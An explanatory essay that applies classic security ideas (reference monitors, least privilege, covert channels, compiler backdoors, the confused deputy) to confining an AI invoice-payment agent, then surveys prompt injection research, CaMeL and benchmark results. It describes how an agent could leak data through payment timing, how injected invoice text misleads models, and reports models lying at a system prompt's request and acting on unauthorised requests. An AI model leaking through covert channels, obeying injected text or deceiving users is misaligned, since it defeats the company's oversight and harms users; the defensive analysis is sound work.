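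Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, was still fairly new in the late 1960s (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share machines that held secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's plan for making this safe.

The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the computer. This did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing a program to take control of the machine. Designers of operating systems had prepared for accidents but dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic. "Tiger teams" had tried to break into several systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson adds that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the team might have missed a flaw.

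The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every request goes through it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but switched this check off while the operating system was working on the user's behalf, so some requests went unchecked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and tiger teams had already broken into it.

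The company can build a small monitor around its invoice agent. The monitor is a short payment program that holds the bank password, which the agent never gets. The agent can only send the program a request with a payee, an amount and an invoice number, and the program decides whether to pay. The agent must not be able to edit the program or its list of payees, or have any other way to move money, such as a company card number in an old email. Like any monitor, the program can block a payment but cannot make the agent request one.

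Anderson's panel was sure that nobody could make the existing systems secure by adding protection afterwards. A company makes a similar mistake if it gives its agent the finance director's login and then adds rules to the prompt. Those rules are not a monitor, because the agent itself decides whether to follow them.

### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Five of them apply directly to the invoice agent.

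| Principle | What it requires | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access the job needs | It can read invoices but not the payroll |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse anything that nobody has expressly permitted | An account missing from the approved list gets no money |
| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time | The payment program looks up the payee again for each payment |
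| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, held separately | A manager must also approve large payments |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the mechanism small and simple | The payment program contains no AI model |

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to discover. A genuine supplier left off a list of permitted accounts soon complains, but if someone leaves a fraudster off a list of forbidden accounts, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

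Complete mediation requires designers to be suspicious of shortcuts that rely on saved permissions. To save time, a programmer might have the payment program load the list of approved suppliers once each morning. If a manager removed a supplier at noon, the program would still treat that supplier as approved until the next day.

Least privilege limits the damage from an error and makes its source easier to find. If money goes missing and only one program can send payments, investigators have one program to examine. Bank safe-deposit boxes use separation of privilege. They need two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open one.

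Saltzer and Schroeder present these principles as warnings, and accept that a good design may break one for a reason. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a monitor that people can bypass or cannot fully analyse fails Anderson's requirements, however few privileges it grants.

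### The most the agent could lose

Suppose the company's account holds £2 million and the agent starts with full access to it. In the worst case, the agent sends all the money to a thief within a minute. The table shows how the worst case changes as the company adds controls one at a time.

| Controls | Most the agent can send in a day without approval | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
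| Payments go only to approved suppliers | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Also, a limit of £20,000 a day | £20,000 | £600,000 |
| Also, a manager approves any payment above £5,000 | £20,000 | £600,000 |
| Also, a manager approves every payment that would take the day's total above £5,000 | £5,000 | £150,000 |

With a balance *B*, a daily limit *L* and *d* days before someone notices and stops the agent, the greatest direct loss is

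the smaller of *B* and *L* × *d*.

A daily limit of £20,000 protects a company that checks its bank statement every evening much better than one that checks every quarter. Without frequent checks, the account could be empty after 100 days. The limit is also weaker if it resets at midnight, because the agent can send £20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another £20,000 two minutes later.

Requiring approval for each payment above £5,000 does not change the worst case, because the agent can send four payments of exactly £5,000. The rule still catches honest mistakes, such as an extra zero on a large bill. Applying the threshold to the day's total stops the agent from avoiding approval by splitting payments, but it gives managers more work. If the company pays 40 invoices of £400 each in a day, the total passes £5,000 at the thirteenth, so a manager has to approve 28 of them.

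The list of approved suppliers changes who gets the money, though it doesn't lower any figure in the table. An honest supplier, unlike a thief, will return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill. The protection the list gives depends on the procedure for changing it. A fraudster may write to a clerk, pretending to be a supplier whose bank details have changed, and if the clerk updates the list, the payment program will pay the fraudster.

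Even with every control in place, the agent can still make many wrong payments that are small and go to approved accounts. It might pay a £400 bill twice because the supplier resent it under a new number, pay for goods that never arrived, or pay a supplier early in a week when the company needs cash for wages.

The table also leaves out indirect losses. An agent that paid nobody would never break a limit, but suppliers would eventually stop delivering, and a lost contract could cost the company more than the thief would have taken. The calculation bounds only the money that leaves the account. For that money, the guarantee depends on the bank, the payment program, and the people who can change the list and the limits, and it requires no proof about the neural network.

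### Leaks through channels nobody designed

A limit on payments does not stop an agent from revealing what it knows. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the program may do its job badly or leak the data. The customer may notice wrong answers, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

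Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others use things that people don't usually think of as messages. If the program charges for its services, its owner must see the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount.

File locks can also carry data. Some systems will not let anyone write to a file while a program is reading it. The program can hold a file open to send a 1 or leave it closed to send a 0, and a second program run by its owner reads the bit by trying to write to the file. With two more files to keep them in step, the programs can exchange a stream of bits.

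A program can send data by working harder at some moments than others, because another program on the same machine can detect the slowdown. Lampson calls this a *covert channel*, one "not intended for information transfer at all". As long as the effect is not zero, however small, information theory provides a code that gets the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

The invoice agent may have such a channel. Suppose it knows what every supplier charges, and one supplier wants to learn a rival's price. The agent cannot write to that supplier, but it chooses when to pay its invoices. If it can release a payment in any of 16 half-hour slots, each payment can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Five payments can carry 20 bits, enough to identify any price up to about £1 million to the nearest pound.

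Lampson's remedy is *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into these channels. The company's payment program could send every approved payment at noon on its due date. The agent could then signal only by withholding a payment. This would carry less information, and the supplier's accounts department would notice it.

Masking works only on channels that someone has found. Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all, even in a moderately complex system. His simplest rule, that a confined program may not call any other program, would be safe but impractical. He also observed that a confined program must not remember anything from one call to the next, which rules out any agent that keeps notes between jobs. Isolation can fail in practice too, as it did when OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages before they attacked Hugging Face.

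### Who built the guard?

The payment program is short enough for someone to read every line, but the computer runs instructions that a compiler produces from those lines. The person reading the program never sees those instructions.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), who co-created the Unix operating system, describes a change he made to a compiler for the language C. Whenever the compiler processed the Unix program that checks passwords, it secretly added a password of Thompson's own, which let him log in as any user.

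Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted the first change, so Thompson added a second. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new version. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source. The source was now clean, but anyone who compiled it with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler.

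Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read about this kind of attack in an Air Force review of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could no longer identify the document. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Wheeler also notes that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and that the group never detected it.

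Recompiling everything does not help if the compiler is already corrupt. Wheeler's method is to use a second compiler as a check. In the simplest case, the makers of a suspect compiler say that it compiled itself from some published source code. To test this:

1. Compile the published source with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler, which should behave as the source code specifies.
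2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The unrelated compiler generates different instructions, so the compiler from step 1 will not match the suspect. But because it follows the same source, it should behave like an untampered version of the suspect and compile that source into identical instructions. If the suspect contains Thompson's attack, it has extra instructions that the result of step 2 lacks.

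Wheeler proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. One assumption is that the unrelated compiler does not carry the same attack. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The unrelated compiler can be slow and basic, so a formally verified one would work well. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that anyone might use for the check.

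A match does not show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it. Thompson also warned that an attacker could hide the same trick in the microcode that controls a processor. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, remove the need to trust the compiler that produced it, but the proof checker is also a compiled program, so its own compiler has to be trusted.

A trained network has no equivalent of the published source. Its developers could train it again from the same data and, if they controlled all randomness, compare the results bit for bit. A match would show where the network came from but not what it does, because neither the data nor the training program describes its behavior.

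### An opponent who picks the moment

Engineers who want a reliable system usually plan for random errors and mistakes. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) calls a computer that suffers from these "Murphy's computer". *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) studies a harder case, a network under an opponent's control. Such a network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

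One of their examples is a British bank whose cash machines had to work while its main computer was busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so the machines could check it without contacting the main computer. A criminal discovered that nothing tied the PIN to the account number. He changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew their money with his own PIN. A random fault would hardly ever turn one customer's account number into another's, but the criminal could do it every time, and he taught others how.

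Designers also protect the wrong thing. Anderson and Needham describe prepayment electricity meters that took tokens bought in a shop. The makers protected the amount of money on each token but not the price of electricity, so a thief could set the price to a fraction of a cent and run a meter almost forever. The company's payment program would have a similar flaw if it checked that an amount was at most 5,000 but ignored the currency. It would then accept a payment of 5,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than twice as much as £5,000.

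Such flaws can go unnoticed for years even in very short designs. Anderson and Needham discuss protocols in which computers exchange a few messages to prove who they are. Researchers took 12 years to find a disastrous flaw in one of these protocols and 17 years to find one in another, which Needham had helped design.

The 17-year-old flaw let an attacker impersonate Alice to Bob. If Alice started a conversation with the attacker, he could pass her messages on to Bob and Bob's replies back to her. The same trick lets you play chess by post against two grandmasters, by playing white against one and black against the other and passing each one's moves to the other. The remedy was to include the participants' names in the messages.

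Anderson and Needham generalise this into a principle of explicitness, under which a message should contain everything its meaning depends on. If the manager approves only "request 17", a dishonest agent could change the payee on that request afterwards. The approval should therefore name the payee, amount, currency and invoice, and the payment program should refuse any payment that differs.

This advice conflicts somewhat with economy of mechanism. Anderson and Needham found that many flawed protocols came from attempts to keep messages short. The company's payment program needs to be small, but it should still check the currency, even if that adds a few lines.

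### The VAX security kernel

In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation took these warnings seriously and tried to build a commercial product that would earn an A1 rating. This was the highest grade in the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure systems, and it required a formal specification of the design and a systematic search for covert channels.

The VAX security kernel divided one of Digital's VAX computers into several *virtual machines*. Each ran its own operating system as if it had the computer to itself, and the kernel controlled what they could share. Anderson's panel had suggested this "shared machine" approach in 1972. The kernel had just under 50,000 lines of code, more than five times as many as seL4 but far fewer than a full operating system. It made the clocks that programs could read less precise, to slow covert channels that rely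 on timing. It ran well enough for its developers to do much of their work on it.

Digital expected too few customers for the kernel and cancelled it in 1990, after field tests but before selling it. US export rules would have limited sales abroad. The system also lacked support for Ethernet, which had become a common way to connect computers. Adding a new device meant changing code inside the kernel and checking the kernel again, while ordinary systems gained features every year.

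Anderson's panel had expected security to pay for itself. It estimated that secure shared systems might cut the cost of running Air Force computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent, mainly because the Air Force could stop buying separate machines and clearing every user to the highest level. That was a good reason to buy a secure system if an organisation already paid for those precautions. Most of Digital's customers didn't, so for them the kernel raised the machine's price and reduced what it could do.

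The cancellation of VAX/SVS is not evidence that its design was insecure. Two decades later, in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) drew lessons from the design on access control, layering and keeping a system small. Virtual machines became a huge commercial success, mostly without security proofs.

Companies can now more easily verify a guard again after each change, because AI can write in weeks a proof that once took years. They may still prefer a product with more features and weaker guarantees, as customers did in 1990.

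### How much carries over to AI agents

These methods suit AI agents well in one respect, because a monitor checks a program's requests without examining its internals and so works equally well on a trained network that nobody understands. It works best when the agent has only a few kinds of action and a simple program can check each one.

Payments are like that, but much of an agent's work is not. To clear a backlog of disputed bills, the agent may have to read old emails, look up delivery records and write to suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the company should grant only the access that the job needs, but people use agents partly to avoid working that out in advance.

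Broad permissions allow harmful actions along with useful ones. Permission to email suppliers covers both a question about a delivery and an exaggerated story about the company's troubles. The monitor can check the address, but it has no simple test for whether the story is exaggerated.

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read price lists but send nothing outside the company cannot easily leak the prices, and neither can one that can email suppliers but not read the lists. An agent that can do both can leak them in one email. Someone reviewing an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs to consider.

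The company can reduce the danger by having one agent read the mail and another request payments, and by revoking each agent's access when the task ends. But the payment agent may then not know that a supplier has admitted overcharging. Passing it a summary of the mail solves this problem, but also lets the mail agent influence the payment agent.

Human approval can guard against mistakes that no simple program can judge, but people come to approve requests by habit. If the manager has 28 payments a day to approve and one in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong payment appears about once every seven working weeks, after nearly a thousand good ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

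Adding a second manager may not help much, because two people, like two programs, can miss the same errors. A second manager who approves whatever the first has approved adds no protection. The two keys in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle protect a vault because different people decide when to turn them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes *psychological acceptability*, the principle that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. For approvals, this favours asking rarely, and mainly about actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The manager should also see the payee and amount as the payment program received them, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

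Official guidance on agents now draws on the same ideas. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers in December 2025 to limit what a system can do when its language model reads text from outsiders, because the model may treat that text as instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends restricting the tools and data that agents can reach and requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

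None of this gives the agent the right intent, and small losses can continue for a long time. An agent that wastes £5,000 every working day stays within the strictest limit in the table and costs the company £1.25 million over 250 days. The limit slows such losses, which gives the company time to look for them. If the agent makes one wasteful payment a day and auditors examine a random tenth of all payments, they will find a wrong one after 10 days on average, when the loss is about £50,000. They still have about a 4% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days.

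## How can a machine tell its operator's instructions from everyone else's?

An agent can do what the company intends only if it can tell the company's instructions from the other text it reads. The invoice agent gets a few lines of instructions from the finance department, then reads thousands of pages written by suppliers, customers and strangers. Any of those pages could contain a sentence that looks like an instruction.

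### The confused deputy

This problem arose long before programs could process English. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

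The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. The compiler should have used Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output.

Tymshare let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because someone would have had to update it for every new sensitive file, and it might have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write to those files.

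Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, which both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so the authority to write to the file always comes with the request. A customer who is not allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and cannot give the compiler one.

The company's payment program could work similarly. When a manager approves an invoice, the program could issue a single-use token for that payee and amount. It would refuse any payment without one. A supplier's email would carry no token, so it could not trigger a payment, however it was worded.

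### Commands and data in one stream

Websites later had a similar problem with databases. A site might ask for a customer's name and paste the answer into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. In an *SQL injection* attack, an attacker enters text that the database reads as part of the command. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the customer's answer separately, so the database can never treat the answer as a command.

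Prompt injection looks like the same problem. Suppose a supplier adds a sentence to an invoice telling a company's AI agent to treat the bill as already approved. A clerk would see that the supplier wrote it, but the agent's model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the supplier's sentence.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an analysis by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

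Filters that look for known attack phrases don't help much, since an attacker can always rephrase. Besides limiting the model's tools, David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. The invoice agent then couldn't pay a supplier's invoice while reading it, because the supplier couldn't make that payment either, so another part of the system would have to make it.

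### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the operator's instructions take priority over anything in a document or web page. Markers in the text show where each part came from. But a model only learns to respond to these markers, and nothing forces it to follow them the way a database follows the structure of a query. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it.

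Models have become harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that their shared model is Anthropic's most robust so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, but that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5. A supplier who writes "your finance director has approved this" might therefore succeed without giving the agent any order to resist.

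A single attack success rate can be misleading because it depends on the setting and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers who could try 200 times succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would reach 79% and 200 would almost never fail, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

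A model may also resist an attack for the wrong reason. If it refuses to send money to a stranger, it may have recognised a theft without noticing that the instruction came from the wrong person. To separate these abilities, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could make models take random, harmless actions. The Google DeepMind team found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably make them do this, even when the models had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The result matters to an operator who wants a machine to do only what they intend, because it concerns actions the operator didn't ask for, whether or not they look like crimes.

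Training against injection can make other mistakes more common. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injected instructions. Neither sent an unwanted email in response to 4,300 ordinary injections. But when asked only to summarise emails, Llama replied to 54% of those that falsely claimed the user had authorised a reply, and SecAlign replied to 88%. Both models replied at almost the same rates to emails that made no such claim, so the main problem was that they ignored the limits of the user's request. SecAlign may have done worse because its training assumed a simpler setting, in which an agent never has to judge when a reply is appropriate.

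### One invoice through CaMeL

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that protects an agent even if the model reading the documents is fooled. It uses two language models. A *planner* sees the operator's request but not the documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A *reader* sees the documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

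Suppose a manager writes, "Pay today's invoice from Smith Ltd." The planner might produce this:

```
invoice = fetch_invoice("Smith Ltd", "today")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", invoice)
account = look_up_account("Smith Ltd")
send_payment(account, amount)
```

| Line | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the invoice | Untrusted, from the supplier |
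| 2 | The reader finds the total | Untrusted, because it depends on the invoice |
| 3 | The interpreter looks up the account in the company's records | Trusted |
| 4 | The interpreter checks the labels, then pays or refuses | |

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to pay a different account. The instruction reaches the reader but not the planner. Because the program uses the reader only to extract a total, the instruction can at most make the reader return the wrong number. It cannot add a payment or change the account.

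The labels protect against the wrong number. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. This rule stops the payment to Smith Ltd, but it would also stop it if the invoice were honest, because the amount would still come from the supplier. To pay anything, the company needs a trusted source for the amount, such as its own purchase order or a manager who confirms it.

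CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' system examines the whole program before it starts, so it can reject one that would pay an invoice before looking up the approval. It can also check that something eventually happens, such as every invoice the program opens being either paid or passed to a manager. It may reject some safe programs because it assumes that a loop could run any number of times.

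### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with two models on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They tried nine attacks on each task and counted only the runs that finished.

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with label checks off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
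| CaMeL with label checks on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

Keeping the planner away from the documents stopped most of the attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a program for that task would never contain. Turning on the checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but CaMeL then completed little more than half as many tasks as without them. These figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but a different system with similar checks had a similar drop in completed tasks on another part of the benchmark.

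Even with its checks turned off, CaMeL is much better protected than an ordinary agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes an older benchmark of 1,054 cases in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. That benchmark differs too much from the tests of CaMeL for an exact comparison.

CaMeL's labels also have gaps. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so CaMeL does not label it as secret, even though anyone who sees the flag learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built a system to close such gaps and proved its main security property in Lean. This property is, roughly, that changing the untrusted data cannot change the probability of any trusted result, except by stopping the program from finishing.

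That theorem allows the planner to make explicit exceptions by *endorsing* untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. Some banking tasks, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it, are impossible without such exceptions. With endorsement, the system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both targeted a task in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. CaMeL's developers say their design is not meant to prevent this kind of attack.

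No label could have settled it, because the user had told the agent to follow the file. A label also wouldn't help with an invoice for goods that never arrived. The company may have authorised every step, and the only thing wrong is that the invoice is false.

Untrusted data can also influence which planned steps happen. If the program pays invoices marked "urgent" today and the rest next week, a supplier can get paid sooner by writing "urgent". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. It extends CaMeL to teams of agents and guarantees that outsiders cannot add new branches, but they can still choose between the existing ones. The planner may also misunderstand the manager, in which case CaMeL will protect the wrong plan.

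### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data doesn't address the harder problem. Suppose a supplier writes, "Your finance director agreed to pay this one early." The sentence contains no instruction, but the company wants the agent to pay early if the claim is true, and not otherwise. An agent that ignores everything suppliers write will miss real agreements.

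The mathematics behind their argument is simple. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the director agreed, and in the other the supplier is lying. The agent must pay with the same probability *p* in both, so

chance of paying the liar + chance of refusing the honest supplier = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

An agent that pays 30% of the time refuses 70% of honest suppliers. Training cannot reduce both errors at once, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

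The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that further checks can remove the ambiguity. For example, the agent could ask the finance director. But they argue that each kind of check covers only some claims and an attacker can keep inventing new claims, so an agent working entirely alone will always face some trade-off.

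This seems right for an agent that has to act on whatever people tell it, but the two errors need not be equally harmful. The company could refuse every early payment that the director has not entered in its own system. An honest supplier would wait a day or two for the director to enter the payment, and a liar would get nothing. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the authority comes from the director's entry and not from the supplier's words. The remedy is harder to apply to an agent that negotiates prices or settles complaints, where much of the useful information comes only from the other side.

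Checking who sent a message helps with part of the problem. In a small test with six agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that requiring agents to sign their messages cut successful injections between them from 31% to 2.8%. But a signature proves only who sent a message. If a supplier's email has misled the agent that reads it, that agent will still sign its own mistaken message.

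Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also show that attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can keep revising them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in under 1% of cases when the attack emails were fixed in advance. When the attacker was another AI model that could revise its email after each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The assistant had instructions to send appropriate replies without asking the user first, so the test left out the most obvious safeguard, user approval.

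Agents sometimes follow the wrong person's instructions even when nobody is attacking them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Like Tymshare's compiler, the models used authority they had for one purpose to do something else. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero. Operators can therefore prevent many of these mistakes by stating the limits of an agent's authority.

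### When the operators disagree

An agent that always knew who wrote each sentence would still need to know whom to follow. A developer trains the model, a company deploys it, and a user gives it tasks. Suppose the company lets suppliers ask its invoice agent about unpaid bills. A supplier wants to be paid today, but the company has told the agent to pay on the due date.

An order of authority settles this. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's instructions above the user's, so the supplier waits. But suppose the company also tells the agent to say that it has already sent the payment. If the company always outranks the supplier, the agent would have to lie. To prevent this, the developer has to give users some protections that the company cannot remove.

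Models do not always stay within such limits. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. System prompts usually contain the deploying company's instructions, so the model was putting the company's instructions ahead of the user's interest in the truth.

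The developer's limits also mean that the most any company can get is a machine that does what the company intends within those limits.

Ranking does not help when the people who disagree have equal authority. Großmann cites work arguing that combining people's preferences can just move the difficult choice somewhere else. Suppose three managers vote on a disputed bill:

| Manager | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
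|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay | Hold | Reject |
| B | Hold | Reject | Pay |
| C | Reject | Pay | Hold |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, because two of the three prefer paying the bill to holding it, two prefer holding it to rejecting it, and two prefer rejecting it to paying it. If they vote first between paying and holding, paying wins but then loses to rejecting. If they vote first between holding and rejecting, holding wins but then loses to paying.

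The company can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing authority by subject, so that the finance director decides when to pay and the chief accountant decides which bills are valid. It could also tell the agent to hold a payment whenever two managers disagree, but this rule favors whoever wants to delay. If the director wants to pay late and the accountant wants to pay early, the director gets the delay.
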